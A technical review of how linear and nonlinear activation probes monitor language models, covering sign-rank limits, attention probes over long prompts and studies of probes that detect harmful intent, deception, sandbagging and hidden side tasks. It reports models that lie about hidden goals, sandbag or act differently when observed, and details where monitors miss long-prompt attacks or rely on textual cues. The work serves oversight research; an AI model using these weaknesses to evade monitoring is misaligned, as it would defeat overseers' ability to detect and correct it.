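A system can avoid Bun and Juvekar's exponential bound by running one linear monitor for capability and another for intent, and raising an alarm only when both flag the conversation. The bound applies when a single weighted sum has to detect both. Running two monitors takes about 2d multiplications instead of d. The same approach covers all 10,000 pairs of capability and intent properties in the earlier example, even if the network doesn't represent any of the conjunctions linearly. The system's miss rate is at most the sum of the two monitors' miss rates.

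Training is harder if each example is labeled only for whether both conditions hold. Fitting a single linear monitor is a convex problem, but learning an AND of two half-spaces is known to be difficult. Bun and Juvekar cite a 2026 algorithm by Alman, Patel and Servedio that learns one under any distribution of inputs in 2^√d steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 4,096, 2^√d is about 2 × 10^19. Real activations may be far easier than the worst case, and a developer who labels capability and intent separately only has to solve two convex problems.

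Joining two monitors by "exclusive or" gains less, because the limits on quadratic monitors also apply to this combination. The two monitors give different outputs exactly when the product of their scores is negative, and a product of two weighted sums is a quadratic polynomial in the activation's coordinates.

### Quadratic and higher-degree monitors

A quadratic monitor can multiply pairs of coordinates before it applies its weights. In the file-deletion example, it can therefore compute the product that shows whether the agent did as asked.

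However, a quadratic monitor is just a linear monitor on a longer activation, which lists the original coordinates and all their products. The sign-rank bound still applies, with a larger number of dimensions. A polynomial of degree D in d coordinates has

$$\binom{d+D}{D}$$

terms, including the constant. For a quadratic monitor on 4,096 coordinates this is about d²/2, or 8.39 million. Forster's bound then gives the following limits:

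| Degree | Terms for d = 4,096 | Smallest number of attributes whose parities can't all be readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 | 25 |
| 2 | 8,394,753 | 47 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 67 |
| 5 | 9.6 × 10^15 | 107 |

For low-rank monitors with 20 directions, going from linear to quadratic raises the limit from nine attributes to 16.

Adding extra terms doesn't protect a monitor from noise, because Forster's cap on the average score holds in any number of dimensions. For 46 attributes the cap is about 10^−7, so even if a quadratic arrangement existed, tiny disturbances would flip many of its answers.

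Quadratic monitors also fail on the hardest conjunctions. The inputs have 2d coordinates, so a quadratic monitor has about 2d² terms, but the conjunctions need 2^Ω(d) dimensions. Two linear monitors joined by AND succeed with far fewer weights, because the property is itself an AND of two linear conditions.

In practice, a full polynomial soon becomes too large to train. For Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 coordinates, a quadratic has 14.5 million terms and a polynomial of degree 5 has about 4 × 10^16. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by building each higher-degree term from powers of 64 weighted sums:

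$$w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

Here z is the average activation over the prompt's tokens. On Gemma, this monitor has 1,381,889 weights, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe, and takes about 1.38 million multiplications per prompt after averaging. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the first step is an ordinary linear probe and the monitor can stop after any degree.

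They trained and tested these monitors on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags. The neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
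| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, with roughly 250 times as many weights. The gap between validation and test scores was much larger. On a held-out part of the training data, the linear probe for Gemma scored 97.83 and the polynomial 98.34, but both scored more than nine points lower on the test set. The polynomial's curved boundary did little to prevent this drop, whatever its cause.

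Some gains were larger than the averages. On another layer of Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes. The polynomial also did better on ToxicChat, a dataset it hadn't been trained on, where false alarms fell from 12.5% to 8.0% of harmless prompts and the share of toxic prompts caught rose from 78.7% to 82.2%.

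Most prompts don't need the extra terms. Oldfield and colleagues also ran the monitor as a cascade that computes the next degree only if the estimated probability of harm is still near one half. With suitable settings, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

### Small neural networks

A neural-network monitor passes several weighted sums through a nonlinear function and combines the results. If each property can have its own weights, the parity bound does not apply to such a monitor. For example, if the activation stores 25 attributes on 25 coordinates, a monitor for any of the 33 million parities can use the 25-neuron design described above, with each neuron counting only the attributes in that parity's set. Sign-rank does not limit this monitor because its answer is not the sign of one weighted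 sum of the activation.

A limit returns if one fixed network has to answer every question and receives the question as part of its input. Let the input consist of b bits for the attributes and b bits that specify which of them to count. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of s threshold units, with whole-number weights of at most W in absolute value. The attributes' contribution to a hidden unit can take at most bW + 1 different values, and inputs with the same contribution get the same answers from that unit. The unit's table of questions and inputs therefore has at most bW + 1 different columns, so its rank is at most bW + 1. The output unit adds up s weighted tables and subtracts a threshold, which gives

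$$\operatorname{signrank} \le s(bW+1) + 1$$

This bound dates from 2001, and Bun and Juvekar state it as O(nsW) for n-bit inputs. Together with Forster's bound, it implies that a fixed network with weights up to 10 needs at least 1.8 million hidden units to answer all parity questions about 60 attributes. If the network can use separate weights for each parity, it needs only 60 hidden units.

These results concern circuits, and applying them to monitors is an inference. Real monitors also use smoother units than thresholds, such as sigmoids, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends a weaker form of the exponential bound for parity questions to two-layer sigmoid networks, showing that no such network of polynomial size can answer them. The result assumes that the weights grow at most polynomially with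 the number of inputs and that the outputs for "yes" and "no" differ by at least an inverse polynomial. Under these conditions, a threshold network with the same number of layers can imitate the sigmoid network with only polynomially more units.

No one has proved a superpolynomial bound for an explicit function on two-layer networks with unrestricted weights, or on three-layer networks even with small weights. For parities, a third layer removes the limit. The first layer can check whether each attribute is both present and on the list, and the remaining layers can count as before. This takes about 2b hidden units. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy* (2021) extends the rank argument to deeper threshold networks, but its bound weakens as more units can be on at once.

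A developer who trains a separate small network for each property therefore avoids all these bounds, but training is no longer convex, so different random starting points lead to different monitors. In the Gemini probe study, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 starting points. Choosing the probe that did best on validation data, rather than a typical one, lowered test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median improvement was only 0.3 points.

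### More layers and more tokens

A monitor that reads several layers has more coordinates to use. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates each, the smallest parity family that Forster's bound rules out has 25 attributes if the monitor reads one layer and 35 if it reads all 32.

Averaging over tokens adds no dimensions, and it can hide a short harmful passage. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average score is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, while the highest score is 10. A monitor that uses the highest score flags the prompt if any token exceeds the threshold. This monitor is an OR of 900,000 linear monitors, so the bounds for a single weighted sum don't apply to it.

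But each additional token also makes a false alarm more likely. If each token of a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the monitor 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining tokens in monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attention probes pass each token's activation through a small neural network and then average the token scores. The weights in this average also depend on the activations, so the probe can concentrate on a few tokens. The "rolling" version computes this average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. They trained the probes only on short prompts, except where noted. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks.

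| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
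| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Linear scores clearly picked up the attacks in long prompts. A linear probe missed nearly all of them when it averaged its scores over the whole prompt, and almost none when it took the highest moving average, although the second version raised far more false alarms. The plain attention probe is nonlinear but still missed 88%. So nonlinear token scores alone didn't solve the problem of long prompts, and how the monitor combined the tokens mattered more.

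Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their performance, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It found similar designs based on highest scores, and its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%. This probe and the rolling attention probe did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but both beat the two linear probes in every comparison on resampled results.

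### Reading again with the question in view

A second reading of the conversation removes the condition that the activation comes before the question. The developer runs a model on the conversation together with a question about it, so the model can compute the answer. One fixed linear monitor could then read the answer for every question, or the model can write it out, as Gemini 2.5 Flash does when used as a classifier.

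In the two-party game, this corresponds to Bob sending Alice his whole question, which takes 25 bits for a parity of 25 attributes. Alice's answer takes one more bit. Forster's bound requires only about 12.5 bits, up to a constant, so the theorem still holds but no longer restricts the size of the activation.

Each new question requires another run of a model. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. They also combined the two, sending a prompt to Flash only if the probe's score fell between two thresholds. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

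### The case for shallow probes

A powerful probe's success is weak evidence about the network, and this problem already arises at degree 2. A full quadratic probe on Gemma's 5,376 coordinates could fit arbitrary labels on up to 14.5 million inputs in general position, far more than the about 69,000 that Oldfield and colleagues trained on.

Testing a probe on new inputs doesn't settle whether the network or the probe computed what the probe detects. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the conjunction of every pair of sparse features linearly readable, with a small error. A neural-network probe that detects a conjunction may therefore show only that the network represents the two parts. Even a linear probe on a later layer might succeed because earlier layers mix features in this way, without any training pressure to compute that conjunction.

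Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a different argument for simplicity, based on the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose two models give identical output scores on every input, and each computes its scores by multiplying its last activation by a matrix. If γ and γ* are the activations and Λ and Λ* the matrices, then

$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x)$$

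for every input x. If the matrices have full rank and the activations span the whole space, we can solve for γ*, which is γ multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix. If the models also add constants to their scores, the activations can differ by a shift as well. A family of probes that depends on the choice of coordinates, such as probes that may use only three products of coordinates, could then find a property in one model and miss it in the other, even though the two behave identically.

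Lee and Kondor therefore require that any such change of coordinates turn each probe in the family into another probe in the family. To keep the family simple, they also require every probe to be a weighted sum of functions from the same finite set. They prove that, apart from the family that contains only zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with thresholds are the degree 1 case.

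ReLU functions show why other families fail. Shifting a ReLU moves its kink, and no weighted sum of ReLUs with kinks elsewhere can reproduce the new kink. A family that contains all the shifts must therefore have infinitely many functions. A neural-network probe with trainable weights can adapt to any change of coordinates, but it doesn't meet the second requirement.

In their experiments, a quadratic probe with a single product term beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC on a task about agreement between tokens. A product should help on this task because testing whether two things match is equivalent to computing their exclusive-or, up to sign. Oldfield and colleagues gained only about a point on harmful prompts, which suggests that harmfulness was already close to linear in the layers they used.

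The symmetry argument matters less to a developer who monitors one fixed model and needs only correct flags, but it has practical relevance when a monitor has to move to another model. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral by aligning only the directions in the two models' activations that the probes could detect.

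## Do these limits explain the failures of real probes?

These limits don't explain most failures of real probes. A probe can also fail because of missing information, computational hardness or poor training, none of which depends on the number of dimensions. If the number of dimensions were the problem, a linear monitor would improve as it read more directions, and a nonlinear monitor would do well on the same few directions where the linear one fails. Hardly any study of real probes reports both comparisons, but many report enough to make another cause more likely.

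### Harmful intent along a single direction

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* covers 12 small models from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version edited to stop refusing requests. Linear monitors fitted on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached a mean AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance) of 0.982. AUROC was still about 0.96 on two collections of harmful requests not used for fitting. Editing a model to stop refusing changed AUROC by at most 0.003.

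(The data contained a trap. Every harmful prompt used for fitting ended in a punctuation mark and almost no harmless one did, so a rule that looked only at the last character would have scored above 0.99. The study stripped the punctuation first.)

The direction depended on how the study condensed a prompt's activations into one vector. One method took the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, and another used only the last token. In the four instruction-tuned models, the two methods' directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each reached an AUROC of 0.91 or more on the other method's activations. Removing the last-token direction lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for last-token monitors, but changed it by at most 0.02 for monitors that used the largest values. So more than one weighted sum can detect harmful intent, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of dimensions. The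 two directions are also much more similar than random ones would be. The cosine of 73 degrees is about 0.3, while two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03.

Sign-rank only limits families of properties, and harmful intent is a single property. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses separate probes for many kinds of harm, which is closer to a family. In all but one layer of the model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance in the probes' weights. Before thresholding, monitors like these produce a table of scores with a rank close to 1. But probes this similar can hardly tell one kind of harm from another, so a developer who needs to do that may need more directions.

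Despite their high AUROC, the monitors caught only 79.7% of harmful prompts when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered a false alarm. A simpler direction, the difference between the two class averages, had an AUROC only 0.007 lower but caught 70.6%. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught just 30.4%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, while detection at 1% false alarms depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. If both classes' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 would mean catching 74% of harmful prompts, and 0.939 would mean catching 45%. ShieldGemma's lower figure suggests that some harmless prompts scored unusually high.

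McKenzie and colleagues report the same weakness in their probes for high-stakes conversations. The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor caught 55%, even though it could reread the whole text and was not restricted to a weighted sum. These errors are also far larger than those a shortage of dimensions would guarantee. If 1,000 coordinates can't represent a family of properties exactly, the guaranteed error rate is only about 0.1%, even for the worst property and mix of inputs.

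### What happens when the telltale words are gone?

Some probes do well because the text reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models that showed the behaviour without ever mentioning it, AUROC was 0.58 for bias (0.74 in the unfiltered test) and 0.51 for sandbagging (0.89 in the unfiltered test).

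An AUROC of 0.51 is practically chance. Either the remaining activations contain little evidence of sandbagging, or the probe had learned to detect talk about sandbagging and had the wrong weights for the behaviour itself. Neither explanation involves dimension, and retraining the probe on examples without the revealing text would help to tell them apart.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the sign of such a probe's score would give an AUROC above 0.90, so a weighted sum could still separate these malicious and benign prompts, but the probe had the wrong weights for them.

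Probes for evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested) have a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format of prompts separately from their origin and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

### Deception probes that learn the wrong direction

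In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a probe had too few dimensions or the wrong weights. They trained a linear probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to datasets of three other kinds of deception. Then they kept only the 100 directions, out of 4,096, along which the role-playing activations varied most, and trained new linear probes on each of those datasets.

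| Target | Trained on role-playing, all coordinates | Trained on the target, 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probe with 4,096 coordinates did worse than the probes with 100, so it didn't lack dimensions. It had learned weights that suited role-playing and little else. Restricting it to the right 8 to 15 directions recovered most of the loss, even though its weights still came only from role-playing data, but finding those directions required labelled examples from the target. When a language model instead picked 19 directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without target data, restricting the probe to them closed 78% of the gap for the insider-trading report but only 25% for sandbagging.

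One direction may still not be enough to detect all kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight. This gap plausibly reflects a limit on linear readout, because the region where at least one of several linear monitors raises a flag is usually not a half-space. Combining a few linear monitors with OR would avoid this limit.

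Lies that come from fine-tuning seem harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared the two using models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. For detectors that didn't read the reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on 13 models fine-tuned to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The paper also reports a calibration error in the code of an earlier deception probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

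Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, on seven of the same models and one new one. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts and let some of them read many tokens and layers. AUROC for false denials of a hidden goal was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. So in most of the earlier failures, the activations did contain the information the probes missed. The new probes combined more training data, access to more tokens and layers, and nonlinearity, which makes it hard to say which change mattered most.

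The same paper gives some indication in a separate test, which used probes to catch AI agents pursuing a hidden side task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments. On most of the larger models, linear and nonlinear probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, small neural networks reading the same tokens and layers scored 0.94, and probes reading more of the model's activations scored 0.98. Results were still improving with more training data at 153,000 examples.

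### A signal that some architectures lose

*Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) looks for a signal of decision quality, meaning how well a model predicts each next token beyond what its own confidence reveals. A linear probe reads a middle layer, and its score is the rank correlation between its output and the model's actual prediction loss, after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. These controls lower the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282 in the smallest GPT-2 model and remove 57.7% of the raw signal on average across 13 models.

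Pythia is a set of models of different sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. In most of them the signal survived, but in every version with 24 layers and 16 attention heads it nearly vanished:

| Pythia model | Coordinates | Layers and heads | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 6 and 8 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 768 | 12 and 12 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 24 and 16 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 16 and 8 | 0.246 |
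| 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 and 16 | 0.106 |

Width doesn't explain the weak signal in the 1.4B model, which has four times as many coordinates as the 70M model but about a third of the signal. Early in training, the 1.4B model's correlation was 0.297 with layers of the same width. The correlation fell later, while the model's predictions kept improving.

Restricting probes to linear readout doesn't explain the failure either. In the models that had lost the signal, the best neural-network probe raised the correlation to at most 0.172, below the lowest linear score among the other Pythia models, 0.208. Most likely, the information is mostly gone from these layers, although a more powerful probe than the ones Carmichael tried might find more. The cause of the loss is less clear. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The training recipe matters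 as well, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have a similar shape and the same width, but their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093.

### How much does nonlinear readout help?

On many tasks, neural-network probes don't beat linear probes by a wide margin, as they usually should if linear readout were often the bottleneck. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used probes to detect whether an agent had read malicious instructions hidden in its material. Linear probes averaged 0.964 over four layers, while small neural networks scored between 0.892 and 0.947. Giving the linear probe three adjacent layers instead of one lowered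 its average to 0.956, so extra coordinates didn't help.

Nonlinear probes outperform linear ones on some tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether various decoders could read a task's answer from a model's activations, in 72 combinations of model and task. Applying the model's own output weights to an intermediate layer was enough in 61 of them. A learned linear adjustment worked in one more, a neural network worked in another five, and no decoder worked in the remaining five. The study also trained each network on shuffled labels as a control. This control was essential for object colours, where the networks put the right answer in their top ten 82–88% of the time with the real labels and 88–99% with the shuffled ones.

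*Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studied probes that read a model's attention heads to check its reasoning, reports the pattern that most resembles a shortage of dimensions. A neural network beat a linear probe in all 84 configurations. As the number of heads increased from 8 to 128, the linear probe kept improving while the network's performance stayed level, as one would expect if a nonlinear monitor could already find the information in a few heads. However, the two probes also differed in regularisation, how they handled unbalanced classes and whether they averaged several models, so nonlinearity may not account for the whole gap.

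Sometimes a probe fails because the network hasn't yet computed the property when the probe reads the activation. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) had a version of GPT-4o read a passage together with a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and then applied a linear probe. This worked substantially better than probing the passage alone, especially with few training examples. The probe was linear and the layer had the same width in both cases, so neither linearity nor width explains why probing the passage alone did worse.

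### Properties that take two executions

A monitor normally sees one run of a model. Suppose an assistant tells a user that their blood type is O+. If the value came from another user's record, the answer is a leak, but the transcript may look exactly like an honest answer. It is a leak because the answer would have changed if the other user's data had been different. Identifying sandbagging, or different behavior when observed, also requires comparing what a model did with what it would have done in another situation. Computer scientists call properties of this kind 2-safety hyperproperties, because it takes two executions to demonstrate a violation.

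Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, bounds how well any monitor can detect such a violation from a single run, or trace. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a violation. Suppose the monitor approves the traces in a set A and blocks the rest. Its balanced accuracy is the average of P₀(A), the share of clean runs that it approves, and 1 − P₁(A), the share of violations that it blocks:

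$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\right] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference that any set A can produce, which proves the inequality. A monitor reaches the bound if it approves exactly the traces that are more likely under P₀. A randomised monitor can't do better, because it only averages over deterministic ones.

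Xu tested nine language models as monitors on 40 kinds of personal data, with four interchangeable values for each. In the hardest version, a random draw decided which value belonged to the user and which to someone else, so clean and leaking transcripts had the same distribution and TV was zero. In other versions, a share λ of the leaks gave a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, which made TV equal to λ. With λ = 0.4, blocking only the mismatches catches 40% of leaks with no false alarms, so balanced accuracy is 70%, which equals the bound.

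At λ = 0, all nine models performed at chance, which is the best possible score. At λ = 1, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. So the models often didn't check for the evidence, even when it was easy to find.

Returning to leaks that a single transcript can't reveal, Xu then varied what the monitor received and whether it had an explicit rule for comparing values:

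| Monitor receives | No rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with the other user's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value from storage | 68.2% | 100% |

When only one transcript was available, the rule required the model to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, far less often than random guessing would, mostly because the models repeated the value they had already seen. In tests on sycophancy, monitors with a single transcript again performed at chance. Xu did not test sandbagging or evaluation awareness and says the argument applies to them by analogy.

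All of these monitors read text, not activations. The proof works equally well if P₀ and P₁ are distributions of activations, but the distance between them may be much larger, because activations can reflect things that a transcript leaves out. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide an example. Two of their models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other. Someone who saw only the denial could do no better than chance. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 95.5%. By the bound, the total variation distance between the two sets of activations was at least 0.91, apart from sampling error. (The activations came from two different models, so they could differ for other reasons too, but the probe had learned from other falsehoods and not from these two models' denials.)

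The bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates unless we allow only sets A that a linear monitor can produce, as a variant of Xu's theorem for restricted classes of monitors permits. In the file-deletion example, TV is 1 because the episodes where the agent did as asked are completely distinct from the others, but the exclusive-or pattern still limits linear monitors to 75% accuracy. Checking whether two runs match can produce the same pattern, so a linear monitor may fail at it even when given both runs' activations side by side.

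*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves a separate, computational limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are properties of an input that no efficient monitor can detect. The paper extends this result to probes on activations, but the extension fails if the network itself computes the property, because the answer may then be easy to read from the activation.

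### An experiment that would isolate a rank limit

A direct test needs a family of properties for which theory predicts how much error each number of dimensions forces. The lists of forbidden tools would work. Suppose an agent has 50 tools, and researchers collect many differently worded episodes in which it uses exactly one of them. Each property is a list, and the monitor must flag the episode if the tool is on it. The condition that Bindua and colleagues proved for monitors that may err then sets a minimum error rate for the worst list, when all tools are equally common:

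| Dimensions, counting the threshold | Minimum error on the worst list |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 15 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

These figures come from counting labellings. The same count implies that nearly all lists have a minimum only slightly lower, so a few hundred random lists would be enough. The researchers would keep the episodes, labels and layer fixed and vary only how many directions the monitors share. At each number, they would train a linear monitor and a small neural network for every list.

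A nonlinear monitor has a much easier task, because it only needs to recognise which of 50 tools the agent used. Even four directions can hold 50 well-separated clusters, and a neural network can assign any labels to them. If dimension is the limit, linear monitors should do badly with few directions and improve as more are added, while neural networks do well throughout. If both do badly with few directions, the projection has probably lost the information or made it too noisy to detect.

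Random directions, or those with the most variance, may be poor choices, so the researchers should also train a shared projection for all the lists together. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide a useful template in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied an auditor's access to a model, number of examples and probe size separately, and kept the best score over several probe designs at each combination. They treat that score as a lower bound on what is achievable, and the scores here should be read the same way. The retrieval experiments showed that changing the loss function alone can greatly reduce the number of dimensions that training needs. Directly optimising the positions of 50 points in the same number of dimensions, without a language model, would show how close training can get to the theoretical minimum.

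Two more controls would rule out the problems in earlier comparisons. Both types of monitor should have the same training examples, class balance and amount of tuning, and the test episodes should use new wording. Monitors trained on labels drawn at random for each episode, instead of for each tool, should then have 50% accuracy on the test episodes.

A final check is to run the linear monitors on all 4,096 coordinates of a layer. Fifty dimensions are enough for every list in this test, so a failure here can't be due to a lack of dimensions. If neural-network monitors succeed on the same activations, then either the monitored network arranged the information badly for linear readout or the linear monitors needed better training.
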